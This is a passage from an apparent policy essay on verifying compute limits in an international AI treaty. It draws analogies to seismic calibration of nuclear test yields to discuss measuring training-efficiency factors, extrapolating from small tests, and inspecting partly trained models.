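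An AI regime could similarly use one intrusive experiment to calibrate a less intrusive check. Once the commission has measured a developer's recipe directly, it knows how models of several sizes trained with that recipe should score. Inspectors can compare later models with those scores and return to the code only when a model scores surprisingly high. The calibration would stop being valid when the developer changed its recipe, and recipes change much more often than the geology of a test site.

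### When small tests do not settle a claim about a large run

The losing side can always object that the commission tested models smaller than the one in dispute. This objection is often reasonable, because some factors change with scale.

Suppose the commission measures a data factor of 2 at 10^22 FLOP and 2.2 at 10^23. Both states accept these measurements but disagree about whether the developer's run is legal. The developer argues that the gain has levelled off at 2.2, which puts its run at 9.9×10^24 effective FLOP. The other state argues that the factor will keep growing by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be about 2.5 at 3×10^24 FLOP, and the run would count as 1.14×10^25 effective FLOP.

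Repeating the same tests would not help. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguishes *random* errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from *systematic* errors, which always push the result in the same direction. Combining independent measurements reduces random error. For example, three seismic methods that were each uncertain by a factor of 2 would together be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. But more measurements with the Nevada formula would not have corrected for the different rock under Kazakhstan. Similarly, a hundred AI tests at 10^23 FLOP could measure the factor very precisely at that size without reducing the doubt about its value at 3×10^24 FLOP.

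Seismologists also faced a question of scale, since the official correction was meant for yields near 150 kilotons and might have been wrong for much larger or smaller ones. The treaty allowed calibration explosions near the limit, so seismologists could settle the question for the explosions that mattered most. A laboratory cannot test an AI factor this way if the reference run would need more compute than the cap allows.

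Inspectors can get some of the missing evidence from the disputed run. When it reaches 2.2×10^24 raw FLOP, they can test a copy of the partly trained model. It should perform about as well as a reference model trained with 6.7×10^24 FLOP if the data factor is 2, or with 10^25 FLOP if the factor is 3. Inspectors would have to allow for the fact that a model usually performs worse partway through a run than at the end of a shorter one. They would also need a reference curve that extends close to the cap. The secretariat could train a reference model with 6.7×10^24 FLOP in about 78 days on 1,000 H100s, but it would have to do this long before the dispute.

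If the regime lacks such a curve, the treaty should say in advance how to extrapolate from the small tests. It could require the commission to assume that any upward trend continues unless the evidence clearly shows that it has ended. In the example, the factor would then be about 2.5, and the developer would have to stop at 2.6×10^24 raw FLOP, about 12% short of its plan. The developer could be right that the gain had levelled off, but it would have known the rule when it designed the run.
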